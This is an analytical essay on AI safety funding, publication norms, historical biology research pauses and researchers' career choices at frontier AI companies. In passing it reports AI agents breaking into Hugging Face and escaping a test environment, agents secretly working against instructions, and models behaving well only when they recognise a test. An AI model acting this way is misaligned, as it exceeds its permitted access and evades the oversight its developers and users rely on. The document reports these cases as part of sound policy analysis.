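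In July 2026 Coefficient Giving awarded up to $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit founded a month earlier. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the group needs. Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up theoretical work on alignment, alongside rigorous experiments, and to pass a small part of the money on to other researchers. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation.

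Governments also fund safety research. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project awarded £27 million to 60 teams in its first round, chosen from more than 800 applications (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). That is an average of £450,000 per team and a success rate of about 7 percent. Another British agency, ARIA, announced £59 million in 2024 for its Safeguarded AI programme, which supports designs with mathematical guarantees of safety.

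AI companies also contribute to the Alignment Project. OpenAI committed $7.5 million in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, and *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the other backers. OpenAI had earlier offered $10 million in its own grants for research on controlling superhuman AI, in a notice reposted in AI Singapore's *Superalignment Fast Grants* (2024). The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes a fund of more than $10 million that several developers and charities jointly finance. A later round gave 11 recipients a total of more than $5 million, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One recipient, Apollo Research, is building monitors that detect when AI agents are secretly working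 against their instructions.

These sums are small beside what companies spend on making AI more capable. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. 80,000 Hours puts total charitable spending on AI safety up to mid-2026 at less than that. At OpenAI's 2024 rate, Coefficient's grant to Resolution would cover about 12 days of research compute, and OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project would cover about 13 hours. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference in research effort, because many safety projects need little compute.

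Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund. Its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their holdings, or $112 billion. Their pledge is voluntary and revocable under its fine print, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), which also reports that the company offers to add up to three dollars for each dollar employees donate.

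Little of this money is available yet, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Not all of it will go to AI safety, since charities for global health and animal welfare also hope for a share. Berger expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. If 5 percent of that went to AI safety, it would be $2 billion a year, slightly more than all the funders in the bulletin expected to give in 2026.

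### What safety researchers study

Safety has become a much larger part of published AI research. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten AI conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. The mix of topics also changed, as this table shows. Its paper counts for 2025 are calculated from rounded shares.

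| Type of safety research | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how models work | 55.9% (19 papers) | 32.5% (about 417) |
| Attacking, testing and constraining models | 18% (6) | 60% (about 770) |
| Theory of goal-directed agents | 17.6% (6) | 0.6% (about 8) |
| All safety papers, including other types | 34 | 1,282 |

The number of theoretical papers hardly changed, although Silva and Oduro conclude that the theoretical work "almost disappeared". Its share fell because everything else grew so much. Research on understanding models lost share in the same way, even though the number of papers on it grew about twentyfold. There were only 34 safety papers in 2020, so a single paper changes a share for that year by 3 percentage points.

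Silva and Oduro did not record who paid for the work, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the growth came from grants. The sharpest rise, from 160 papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024, followed the release of ChatGPT, which gave researchers an obvious and inexpensive system to study. Funding grew over the same period, but many people would probably have written papers about attacks on chatbots without the extra funding. Nearly 94 percent of the safety papers rely on automated scores, and a researcher can test an attack on a public model for little money.

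Grants are more likely to change the field's direction where conferences and companies provide little support. Resolution's theoretical programme is one example, and the first round of the Alignment Project included work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science. These funders are supporting work that has little other backing, as CIFAR did with neural networks.

Some of the dangers that donors mention most often hardly appear in the conference record. Research on controlling misaligned models, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk accounts for 28 of the 2,182 safety papers over the six years. The true amount is larger, because Silva and Oduro left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where much of this work appears. The count also depends on the definition of safety. Silva and Oduro compared their results with another team's classification and found that they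 had counted only 27 percent of that team's safety papers as safety.

Silva and Oduro's main criticism is about whose safety the field studies. Only 11 percent of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78 percent of AI ethics papers, and no safety paper names Black communities. Some of this gap follows from the definitions, which count most research on bias as ethics, but Silva and Oduro found the same pattern in measures that don't depend on them. Still, the number of ethics papers at these conferences nearly quadrupled and their share stayed between 5 and 7 percent, so safety research has not pushed ethics research out.

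### Few donors, with fortunes tied to AI

According to the bulletin's figures, Coefficient provided nearly three quarters of the listed money in 2025, so its beliefs about which research is useful matter a great deal. Other grantmakers hold very different beliefs. In *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, one grantmaker writes that evaluations of models are "massively overinvested" and that interpretability is mostly harmful to fund, because it may help developers make models more capable before it helps anyone align them. Interpretability is the largest topic in Silva and Oduro's sample of safety papers, so the field could look quite different within a few years if this grantmaker controlled Coefficient's budget.

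Funders have tried to involve more people in funding decisions. Resolution will pass on some of its grant, and FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes a $12 million programme for academics and independent researchers, also funded by Open Philanthropy. FAR.AI accepts only researchers nominated by established experts, because it has too few people to assess open applications. These arrangements add decision-makers but not independent sources of money. The new donors may help more, since Coefficient's share will fall to a little over half in 2026 if the bulletin's guesses are right.

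Many of the new donors' fortunes depend on AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Redwood Research was one of the groups OpenAI brought in to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, and that money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Donors whose wealth comes from Anthropic would be in a more awkward position if they paid for a similar investigation of Anthropic.

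The conflict is greatest when a grant supports slower development. If a strict limit on capability research halved Anthropic's share price, the value of the founders' pledge would fall from $112 billion to $56 billion. A donor could believe in such a limit and still hesitate to fund a campaign for it. Technical safety research doesn't create this conflict, because it makes the company's products safer without restricting their sale. Donors with AI shares are therefore likely to favour technical work, even if nobody tells them to.

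There is at least one clear exception. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The bulletin lists speed limits, off-switches and licensing-style checks on data centres among the efforts he wants to support. The link between safety funding and share prices also has an advantage, because if AI advances quickly, the shares will probably rise and donors will have more money for safety when it is most urgent. If investors lose confidence in AI, the money will shrink, but so may the companies' budgets for capability research. This works only if donors sell in time, and a crash caused by a serious accident could reduce safety budgets just when more safety work is needed.

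Donors can also misjudge which organisations will reduce risk. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and gained a seat on its board. Open Philanthropy meant the grant to give safety more influence inside a leading laboratory, but it also supported an organisation that later set off a commercial race. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post called the grant "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and asked Coefficient to examine publicly what had gone wrong.

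### Whether the money changes anything

A grant changes nothing if the work would have happened anyway. 80,000 Hours argues that this is less common than it seems, because good opportunities are hard to find and may not last. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers. Coefficient quickly gave them money to start a new organisation, and she thinks a slower process would have lost them. This evidence, like that in other such examples, comes from the person who made the grant. The NIH study is more reliable because it compares applicants who won grants with similar applicants who didn't, and no AI safety funder appears to have published a comparable study.

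Coefficient believes that people to assess grants are now scarcer than money. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and said that without that person the money would usually go unspent for another year. The blogger Scott Alexander found this hard to believe. He named five established safety organisations that could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes millions after temporary staff have spent a month or two investigating.

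Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might be short of money. It might want to depend less on Coefficient, or have received a Coefficient grant too recently for another review. The work it could do with more money might also be useful but fall below Coefficient's standard. He added that the new staff would spend most of their time finding gaps and founders, which takes much longer than judging applications.

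Another critic, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that there were about 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. Since many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants, he doubted that the field needed more grantmakers and suggested that some should do research instead. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the number of grantmakers should be compared with the number of people who could enter the field if someone funded them. That is a fair answer if the main difficulty is finding newcomers, but it doesn't explain why established groups must wait.

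A funder could also investigate grants less. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker, believes funders have already lowered their standards of investigation over the past year. Whether they should go further depends on how often careful checks stop a harmful grant. Coefficient has not published figures on how often this happens, but the dispute over the OpenAI grant shows that a large mistake can matter more than many small successes.

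### Competing for people and chips

Extra money is of limited use if there are too few experienced people to hire. This shortage even affects grantmaking. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* explains that the best candidates for grantmaking jobs could also succeed as researchers, and most of them don't want to leave research. If Coefficient persuades one to become a grantmaker, the field loses some research.

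Resolution says it pays well above the usual nonprofit or academic salary but can't match the shares that frontier developers offer. What the grant achieves will depend on where Resolution finds its staff. Hiring from a smaller safety group mostly moves people within the field, though they may accomplish more with better resources. Hiring from a capability team adds to safety research and slows that team slightly. If the grant helps train someone new, safety research grows without taking anyone from capability research. Training usually takes longer than hiring, though, and Resolution thinks superintelligence may arrive within a few years.

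Outside researchers can partly avoid the shortage of compute by choosing topics that need less of it. Resolution plans small and medium-sized experiments but no large training runs, and it argues that AI systems can now make real progress on theory, where researchers have more ways to check a result. Its researchers will still need a lot of compute to run AI models for that work. If they buy it from frontier developers, part of the grant will go to the companies whose pace they are trying to match.

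## How professional norms restrain or redirect research

Professional norms work through researchers' concern for what their peers think, so they can influence people over whom donors have little sway, such as those who already have well-paid jobs at frontier developers. Biologists have several times used norms to postpone or prevent dangerous experiments. In machine learning, norms have so far mostly changed how researchers describe and release their work.

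### How a norm works

For a norm to work, members of a profession must expect certain conduct from one another, be able to see when someone departs from it, and make the departure costly. The cost may be a rejected paper, a lost job offer or the contempt of colleagues. Some members will comply even when nobody is watching because they agree with the norm, which is what Baum's intrinsic measures try to achieve. The others will comply if

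gain from breaking the norm < p × C × q

Suppose a researcher gains 10 from breaking a norm, colleagues have an 80 percent chance of noticing, and the penalty is 20 if all of them disapprove. If everyone upholds the norm, the expected penalty is 16, which is more than the gain. The penalty shrinks in proportion to the share of colleagues who still uphold the norm, so if that share falls below 62.5 percent, the expected penalty drops below 10. More people then break the norm, which lowers the share further, so a norm that has held for years can collapse quickly.

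Secrecy lowers p, the chance that a violation is detected. If p is 40 percent, the expected penalty is at most 8, which is too small to deter violations even if everyone supports the norm. Commercial success also weakens the norm because it raises the gain from violating it.

### What machine learning rewards

The profession already has strong norms about what makes a good paper. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) studied 100 highly cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's leading conferences. The researchers went through the main non-technical parts of each paper sentence by sentence, noting every quality presented as desirable.

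Performance appeared in 96 percent of the papers, efficiency in 84 percent and novelty in 77 percent, while 68 percent mentioned no societal need the work might meet and 98 percent mentioned no possible harm. Authors write partly to please reviewers, so these figures are better evidence of what the profession rewards than of what researchers privately care about. The share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24 percent in 2008–09 to 55 percent in 2018–19.

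Researchers are expected to show that their methods perform well, and benchmarks measure that performance with a number. A shared test lets everyone see whether a new method beats last year's, and thousands of people can work towards the same target without anyone directing them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) recounts an argument by Koch and Peterson that this narrows research. Several older methods faded after deep learning took off around 2014, partly because benchmarks suited methods that improve reliably with more computing power. If researchers need a record score to publish in the best places, improving a proven method is the safest choice for their careers.

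People who create popular benchmarks can steer the field. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), research increasingly concentrates on a few datasets, often from a few powerful institutions. Safety researchers can do this too, for example by publishing a good test for lying that gives others a score to improve. They might also restrain research by declining to build a benchmark. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI systems still can't keep learning over long periods partly because nobody has a strong benchmark for it.

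Both tactics can backfire. Under Goodhart's law, people start to exploit a measure once it becomes a target, so a model may learn to pass the lying test without becoming more honest. A test of a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, also gives developers a way to measure their progress towards it. Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with capability, so a popular benchmark could lead people to do capability research while calling it safety research.

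### Recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research and mirror life

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria. Researchers appear to have kept to the pause.

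About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger, but that the riskiest experiments should wait. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which Roy Curtiss's group in Alabama took more than a year to produce. The NIH issued binding rules for its grant-holders in June 1976, then relaxed them within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

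Asilomar changed what biologists did. It delayed some experiments, in some cases by two years or more, because they required a protection that nobody had built when the pause began. The rest of molecular biology continued. The timing also helped, because few people had a commercial reason to resist the pause in 1974. Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, started in 1976.

Gain-of-function research makes a pathogen more harmful or better at spreading, usually to learn how it might evolve. In 2011 two teams, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such work, which they extended to about a year. They then resumed it, although other scientists still disagreed about whether it was worth the risk.

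In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the American government stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The NIH later exempted about half of the roughly 20 affected projects. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. These measures stopped particular projects because the government was paying for them, but they didn't bind foreign laboratories or create agreement among virologists.

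The most recent case concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of life's molecules could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so it might escape the immune defences and natural predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. In December 2024, 38 scientists called in the journal *Science* for researchers not to create one and for funders not to support attempts. They thought creating one was at least a decade away. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

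Scientists continued the discussion at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, but found it harder to agree on how far related research should go. Mirror-image proteins could become long-lasting medicines. A mirror ribosome (the part of a cell that makes proteins) would help to produce them, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. The norm has required little sacrifice so far because nobody has had to give up a product, and it will be harder to follow if mirror-image medicines become profitable.

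Frontier AI differs from these fields in most of the conditions that helped biologists:

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Gain-of-function, 2014 | Mirror life, 2024 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the field | Small | Small | A few laboratories | Thousands of people at competing companies |
| Visibility of the work | Mostly published | Mostly published | Mostly published | Much of it secret |
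| Money at stake | Little until 1976 | Little | Little so far | Very large |
| Main funders | Could withdraw grants | Stopped new grants | Have little reason to pay for it | Investors who want progress |

The biologists could also name the experiments they wanted to stop. A norm against "capability research" would be much vaguer, and researchers could honestly disagree about whether they had broken it. However, AI companies depend on a small number of elite researchers, and *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that some of them have repeatedly challenged executives at OpenAI and other leading companies. If those researchers agreed on a specific limit, they might be able to enforce it.

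### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried to establish a norm of cautious release in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2. It worried that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so at first it published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, then the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. It said at the time that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

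Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University released a model the same size as OpenAI's, trained by a similar method, which showed how little time a single developer could gain by holding back. Another independent researcher, Connor Leahy, had planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. The norm therefore influenced at least one person over whom OpenAI had no authority, but it could not prevent a release if even one team was unpersuaded.

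The delay in releasing GPT-2 led to some safety research, with OpenAI and outside groups studying misuse and ways to detect machine-written text. It did not stop OpenAI from building a stronger model, GPT-3, which followed in 2020 and had more than a hundred times as many parameters. The norm mainly affected when other people could use GPT-2.

### What authors wrote in impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, both good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and found that they averaged 169 words. About 10 percent of papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The rate was 25 percent for theory papers and 1 percent for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Authors tended to discuss benefits more than harms.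 OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had the longest statement, at 4,337 words, so a developer could examine the dangers at length and still build the model.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) closely read 300 of the statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Some authors described specific harms and ways to reduce them, while others mentioned only benefits or wrote that the consequences would depend on how people used the work. The conference's instructions gave authors little reason to do more. The conference said on one page that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but on another that reviewers could reject a paper on ethical grounds. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers in which authors saw the requirement as a burden, and most of those who wrote a statement spent less than two hours on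 it.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021 and introduced a checklist. In the current version, authors report whether their paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answered "No", explaining that it briefly covered a benefit but no harms. The answer shows how little the checklist demands, though harms may well be remote for such a paper.

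Reviewers can put more pressure on authors by flagging an ethical concern. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) investigated whether these flags change the research. They used ICLR, another leading conference, because it publishes the reviews of rejected papers. Among 47,893 submissions, they found 2,498 with an ethics flag, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They found later versions of 446 of those papers and compared each with the original submission.

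| Change related to the ethical concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly to the wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| To methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17.0% |

The 76 changes included new safety tests, consent from participants and the removal of personal identifiers. Some may have been unrelated to the flag. Nishi and colleagues also found that authors often promised concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version. New reviewers usually had no way of knowing about the earlier concern, so authors faced no penalty for breaking the promise.

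The study can't count authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, so it may underestimate the effect on research. It also leaves out papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have made changes before publication. Still, it is the best available evidence, and it suggests that conference ethics rules change what authors say more often than what they study. One reason is that authors have usually finished the experiments before any reviewer sees the paper. Nishi and colleagues recommend reviewing ethics before the experiments begin and having authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit.

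### From open publication to secrecy

When OpenAI started in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. It has since become much more secretive. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) gives two explanations. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, argued that releasing powerful models openly would prove unwise. Other observers noted that the secrecy began when the models became commercially valuable. Either motive would lead a company to be secretive, so an outsider can't easily tell which one it is acting on.

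At Google DeepMind, the commercial motive is clearer. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that the company had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some "strategic" papers about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces a passage quoting a researcher who could not imagine the company now publishing its work on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google published that design in 2017, and its rivals built their products on it.

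*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that leading companies and universities published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at DeepMind. Many younger companies hardly publish. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) reports that the Stanford scientist John Ioannidis studied 317 private AI companies that had each been valued at over $1 billion. Over half had never produced a paper whose first or corresponding author worked for them. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, but only eight had published five or more such papers. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, which many companies prefer, so it understates how much they disclose.

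Developers can release a model's weights without revealing how they made the model. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models that disclosed their training data accounted for over 79 percent of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2022 but only 39 percent in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) ranked Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, three of the best-known developers of open models, in the bottom half.

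DeepMind may have lost some researchers because of its secrecy. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports data from the company Zeki showing that in mid-2023 DeepMind hired about 12 research and engineering staff for each one who left, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's publication rules contributed to the decline. But the largest group of recent leavers (25 percent) went to Anthropic, which publishes far fewer papers than DeepMind. Pay, shares and DeepMind's shift from open-ended science to products probably mattered more.

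That shift also makes it hard to tell whether secrecy changed what people studied. DeepMind moved researchers to its Gemini models because it wanted better products, and it would probably have done so under any publication policy. Secrecy mainly changed what outsiders could learn. Companies may next hide the models themselves. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only 20 percent expected a public release. Keeping the models internal would make norms harder to enforce, because colleagues elsewhere could not see a breach.

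### Publishing safety results that also help capabilities

Suppose a safety team discovers a training method that makes a model lie less and solve harder problems. If the team publishes it, every developer can build a model that is both more honest and more capable. Publication therefore increases both the benefit and the downside in the earlier test for funders.

Supporters of openness point out that a safety method protects people only from models whose developers know about it. Other researchers also need the details to check whether it works. A company that can withhold dangerous results can also hide embarrassing ones. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, former DeepMind researchers said the company held back work that showed its own models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. *AI labs sought control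 over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI, citing trade secrets, have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish.

One argument for withholding a result is that nobody can take it back once others have read it. Publishing gives any capability gain to careless developers as well as careful ones, and may show attackers how to get around a safeguard. A public warning can also spur on a rival. But withholding a result helps only until someone else finds it, and it doesn't slow the company that made the discovery, which can use the method in its next model. Withholding also delays rivals' safety gains along with their capability gains.

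The best choice depends on what the result contains. Evidence that a model lies is useful to almost everyone outside the company and does little to make another model stronger, so there is a good case for publishing it by default. A training recipe with a large capability gain and a small safety gain is a better candidate for restriction. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, makes a similar distinction between the evidence for a safety claim and the details of the technology. Drug companies publish trial protocols and side effects, for example, but not how to manufacture the drug. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure:

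| Level | What researchers release |
|---|---|
| Public | Code, data where the law permits, tests and results |
| Public with redactions | The same, without details that would increase capabilities or help attackers |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders who check the work |
| Delayed release | The existence of the result and the reason for delay now, the rest when the risk has fallen |

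A committee with at least one independent reviewer would have to approve each restriction. It would publish its members' names, the kinds of material withheld and a date or condition for reconsidering it. Outsiders could appeal its decisions. This would make it harder for a company to pass off a commercial secret as a safety precaution, though safety and openness would still conflict.

### Standards of evidence for safety claims

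Navaie's disclosure levels are part of a wider proposal for stricter norms in alignment research. Capability researchers can show what a system does well on average, but alignment researchers have to show that a system won't do something catastrophic, even rarely or when someone tries to provoke it. A model may also behave well only because it recognises the test. Navaie therefore wants researchers to register their plans in advance, report failures, and have an independent team try to break any major safety claim. Exploratory work would face lighter requirements than claims that a company uses to justify releasing a model.

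In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed remaining risks or uncertainty in some substance, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent check of its main claim. With no cases in a sample of n papers, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval that Navaie uses is

z² / (n + z²) = 3.84 / (10 + 3.84) = 27.8%, where z = 1.96

If the sample is representative, independent checks are probably uncommon, though they could still occur in a quarter of papers. Navaie coded all ten papers alone and calls the result indicative.

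A separate audit scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each proposed norm. Navaie concludes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers. The published scores don't fully support this, because two of the four groups averaged 1 (partial compliance) and a third averaged 0.75. The evidence that papers lack structured records of uncertainty is more consistent, since every paper scored zero on that norm.

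Stricter standards would slow safety research at first, because researchers would spend time documenting their work and checking one another's claims. They could also save time later by keeping people from building on methods that don't work. A company that adopts them alone may fall behind its rivals, so Navaie looks to institutions that can impose them on everyone. Conferences could require independent checks before accepting major safety claims, and regulators could write similar requirements into their codes. Funders could set aside 5 to 10 percent of their safety budgets for teams that try to refute prominent results. The funding is the easiest of these to arrange, because it doesn't require any developer to slow down.

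### How a standard wears away

A profession can also lose a good norm without anyone deciding to abandon it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people depart slightly from a safety standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. She developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. On the night before the launch, engineers warned that the cold might make the seals fail. Managers expected them to prove that the launch was unsafe, when those who wanted to fly should have had to prove that it was safe.

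The 24 shuttle flights before *Challenger*'s last mission were weak evidence of safety. If each flight had a 4 percent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be 0.96²⁴, or about 38 percent. An AI developer that has released several models without a catastrophe has even weaker evidence of safety, because each new model is more capable than the ones before it.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the same process may be under way at AI companies. They describe four causes and illustrate them with three disasters:

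- **Production pressure** makes safety work look like an obstacle. NASA's launch schedule had already slipped several times before *Challenger*.
- **False assurance from past success** leads people to treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety, as with the shuttle's seals.
- **Structural secrecy** keeps warnings from people who could act on them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which partly melted down in 1979, operators had learned to handle small faults informally, without systematic reports.
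- **Weakening oversight** lets companies judge themselves. Boeing employees did much of the official safety analysis for the 737 MAX, which crashed twice in 2018 and 2019.

Barkett and colleagues see all four problems in AI development, where companies race one another, cite earlier releases as reassurance, separate safety teams from the people who decide on releases, and write the policies meant to restrain them. But they chose three cases that ended in disaster, so the comparison can't show how often organisations with these problems avoid disaster. They acknowledge that the evidence fits normalisation but doesn't prove it, because companies may also revise their rules as they learn.

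What prompts a company to change its safety rules may show whether it is learning or letting its standards slip. A company that is learning would change its rules when new safety information appears, while one whose standards are slipping would loosen them when rivals move ahead. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause fits both descriptions, since the company cited both its rivals and the difficulty of interpreting its own tests. OpenAI's decision to pause training after its agents escaped a test environment looks more like learning. Researchers would need to compare many such decisions over several years to say which pattern is more common.

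To make drift less likely, Barkett and colleagues recommend that a company advance a model to the next stage of release only when it has positive evidence that the stage is safe. The people who can stop a release should not report to those under pressure to ship it. Safety staff should be able to object in writing and receive a written answer. These rules would keep the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, even after many releases without an accident. They would also delay some products, so a company under pressure from rivals would be tempted to treat each exception as minor.

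## How researchers act through jobs and public statements

A researcher who thinks a company is taking too much risk can join it and argue from inside, resign from it, or sign a public statement with others. These actions require no budget or legal authority, but they can put pressure on frontier developers, which depend on a few people who are hard to replace.

### The case for joining a frontier developer

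Safety researchers at a frontier developer can study models before release, talk daily to the people who train them, and get safeguards into products without persuading the company from outside. They may also influence its leaders. If safety researchers turn these jobs down, the company will probably hire people who worry less about the risks.

Replaceability both supports and weakens this argument, as it does with research projects. If an equally good candidate was waiting, an engineer who speeds up training adds little capability, but a safety researcher also adds little safety. Joining therefore makes most sense for people with unusual skills.

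Carlsmith (2025), whose idea of capability restraint Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow, applied the argument to his own case in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. After almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, he was leaving to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He thought he was especially suited to this work. After years of writing about frontier AI from a distance, he also wanted to see how companies develop it.

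One objection was that the document might not matter much, because most of the danger probably comes from models that disobey their instructions. Carlsmith gave this some weight, but replied that a model could also cause a catastrophe by following badly written instructions, as King Midas suffered from getting exactly what he asked for. The document could also affect how easily people can use the model to seize power.

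Carlsmith put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10 percent or more, and thought no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He wrote that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would let these companies try. He still expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, because a frontier developer can do some useful things that outsiders can't, such as showing how to test for danger and sharing credible evidence of it. He admitted that he was less sure of this than he would like.

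### What critics say about joining

Critics of this choice argue that a company such as Anthropic intensifies the race and brings dangerous systems closer, whatever its staff intend. Carlsmith answered that his own work could be worthwhile even if the company did more harm than good. He also thought there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and wished he were more confident that it would. Three months later, Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise to pause, which gives less reason to expect that it would drop out.

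In an interview quoted by a commenter on Carlsmith's post, Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said he personally would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether a pause would lead governments or other companies to act. An employee who joins to call a halt may therefore find that the decision depends on what rivals are likely to do.

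Some people would rather work on restraining AI development, and think they can do so better from outside AI companies. Carlsmith agreed that restraint was extremely important but didn't want everyone to work on it, because a pause gives time for safety research and somebody has to do that research. His answer was weaker on the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's safety researchers, which may make them think alike and leave governments and nonprofits short of talent. He accepted that he was adding to this problem.

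Joining a company also lends it credibility. Carlsmith published his doubts partly so that people wouldn't mistake his move for approval. He also negotiated the right to keep writing freely about subjects other than his work at Anthropic, if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. Anthropic would have to approve what he wrote about his work there. One reader pointed out that many Anthropic employees seem to share his views, yet they don't appear to guide the company's lobbying. If so, the company gains credibility from its worried employees without adopting their politics.

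In the sharpest dispute, a commenter argued that people who judge whether a model is safe should not own shares that would lose value if they found it unsafe. An Anthropic employee replied that his shares hardly affected his decisions, and that friendships, status and wanting to stay on good terms with colleagues probably biased him more. Another reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them.

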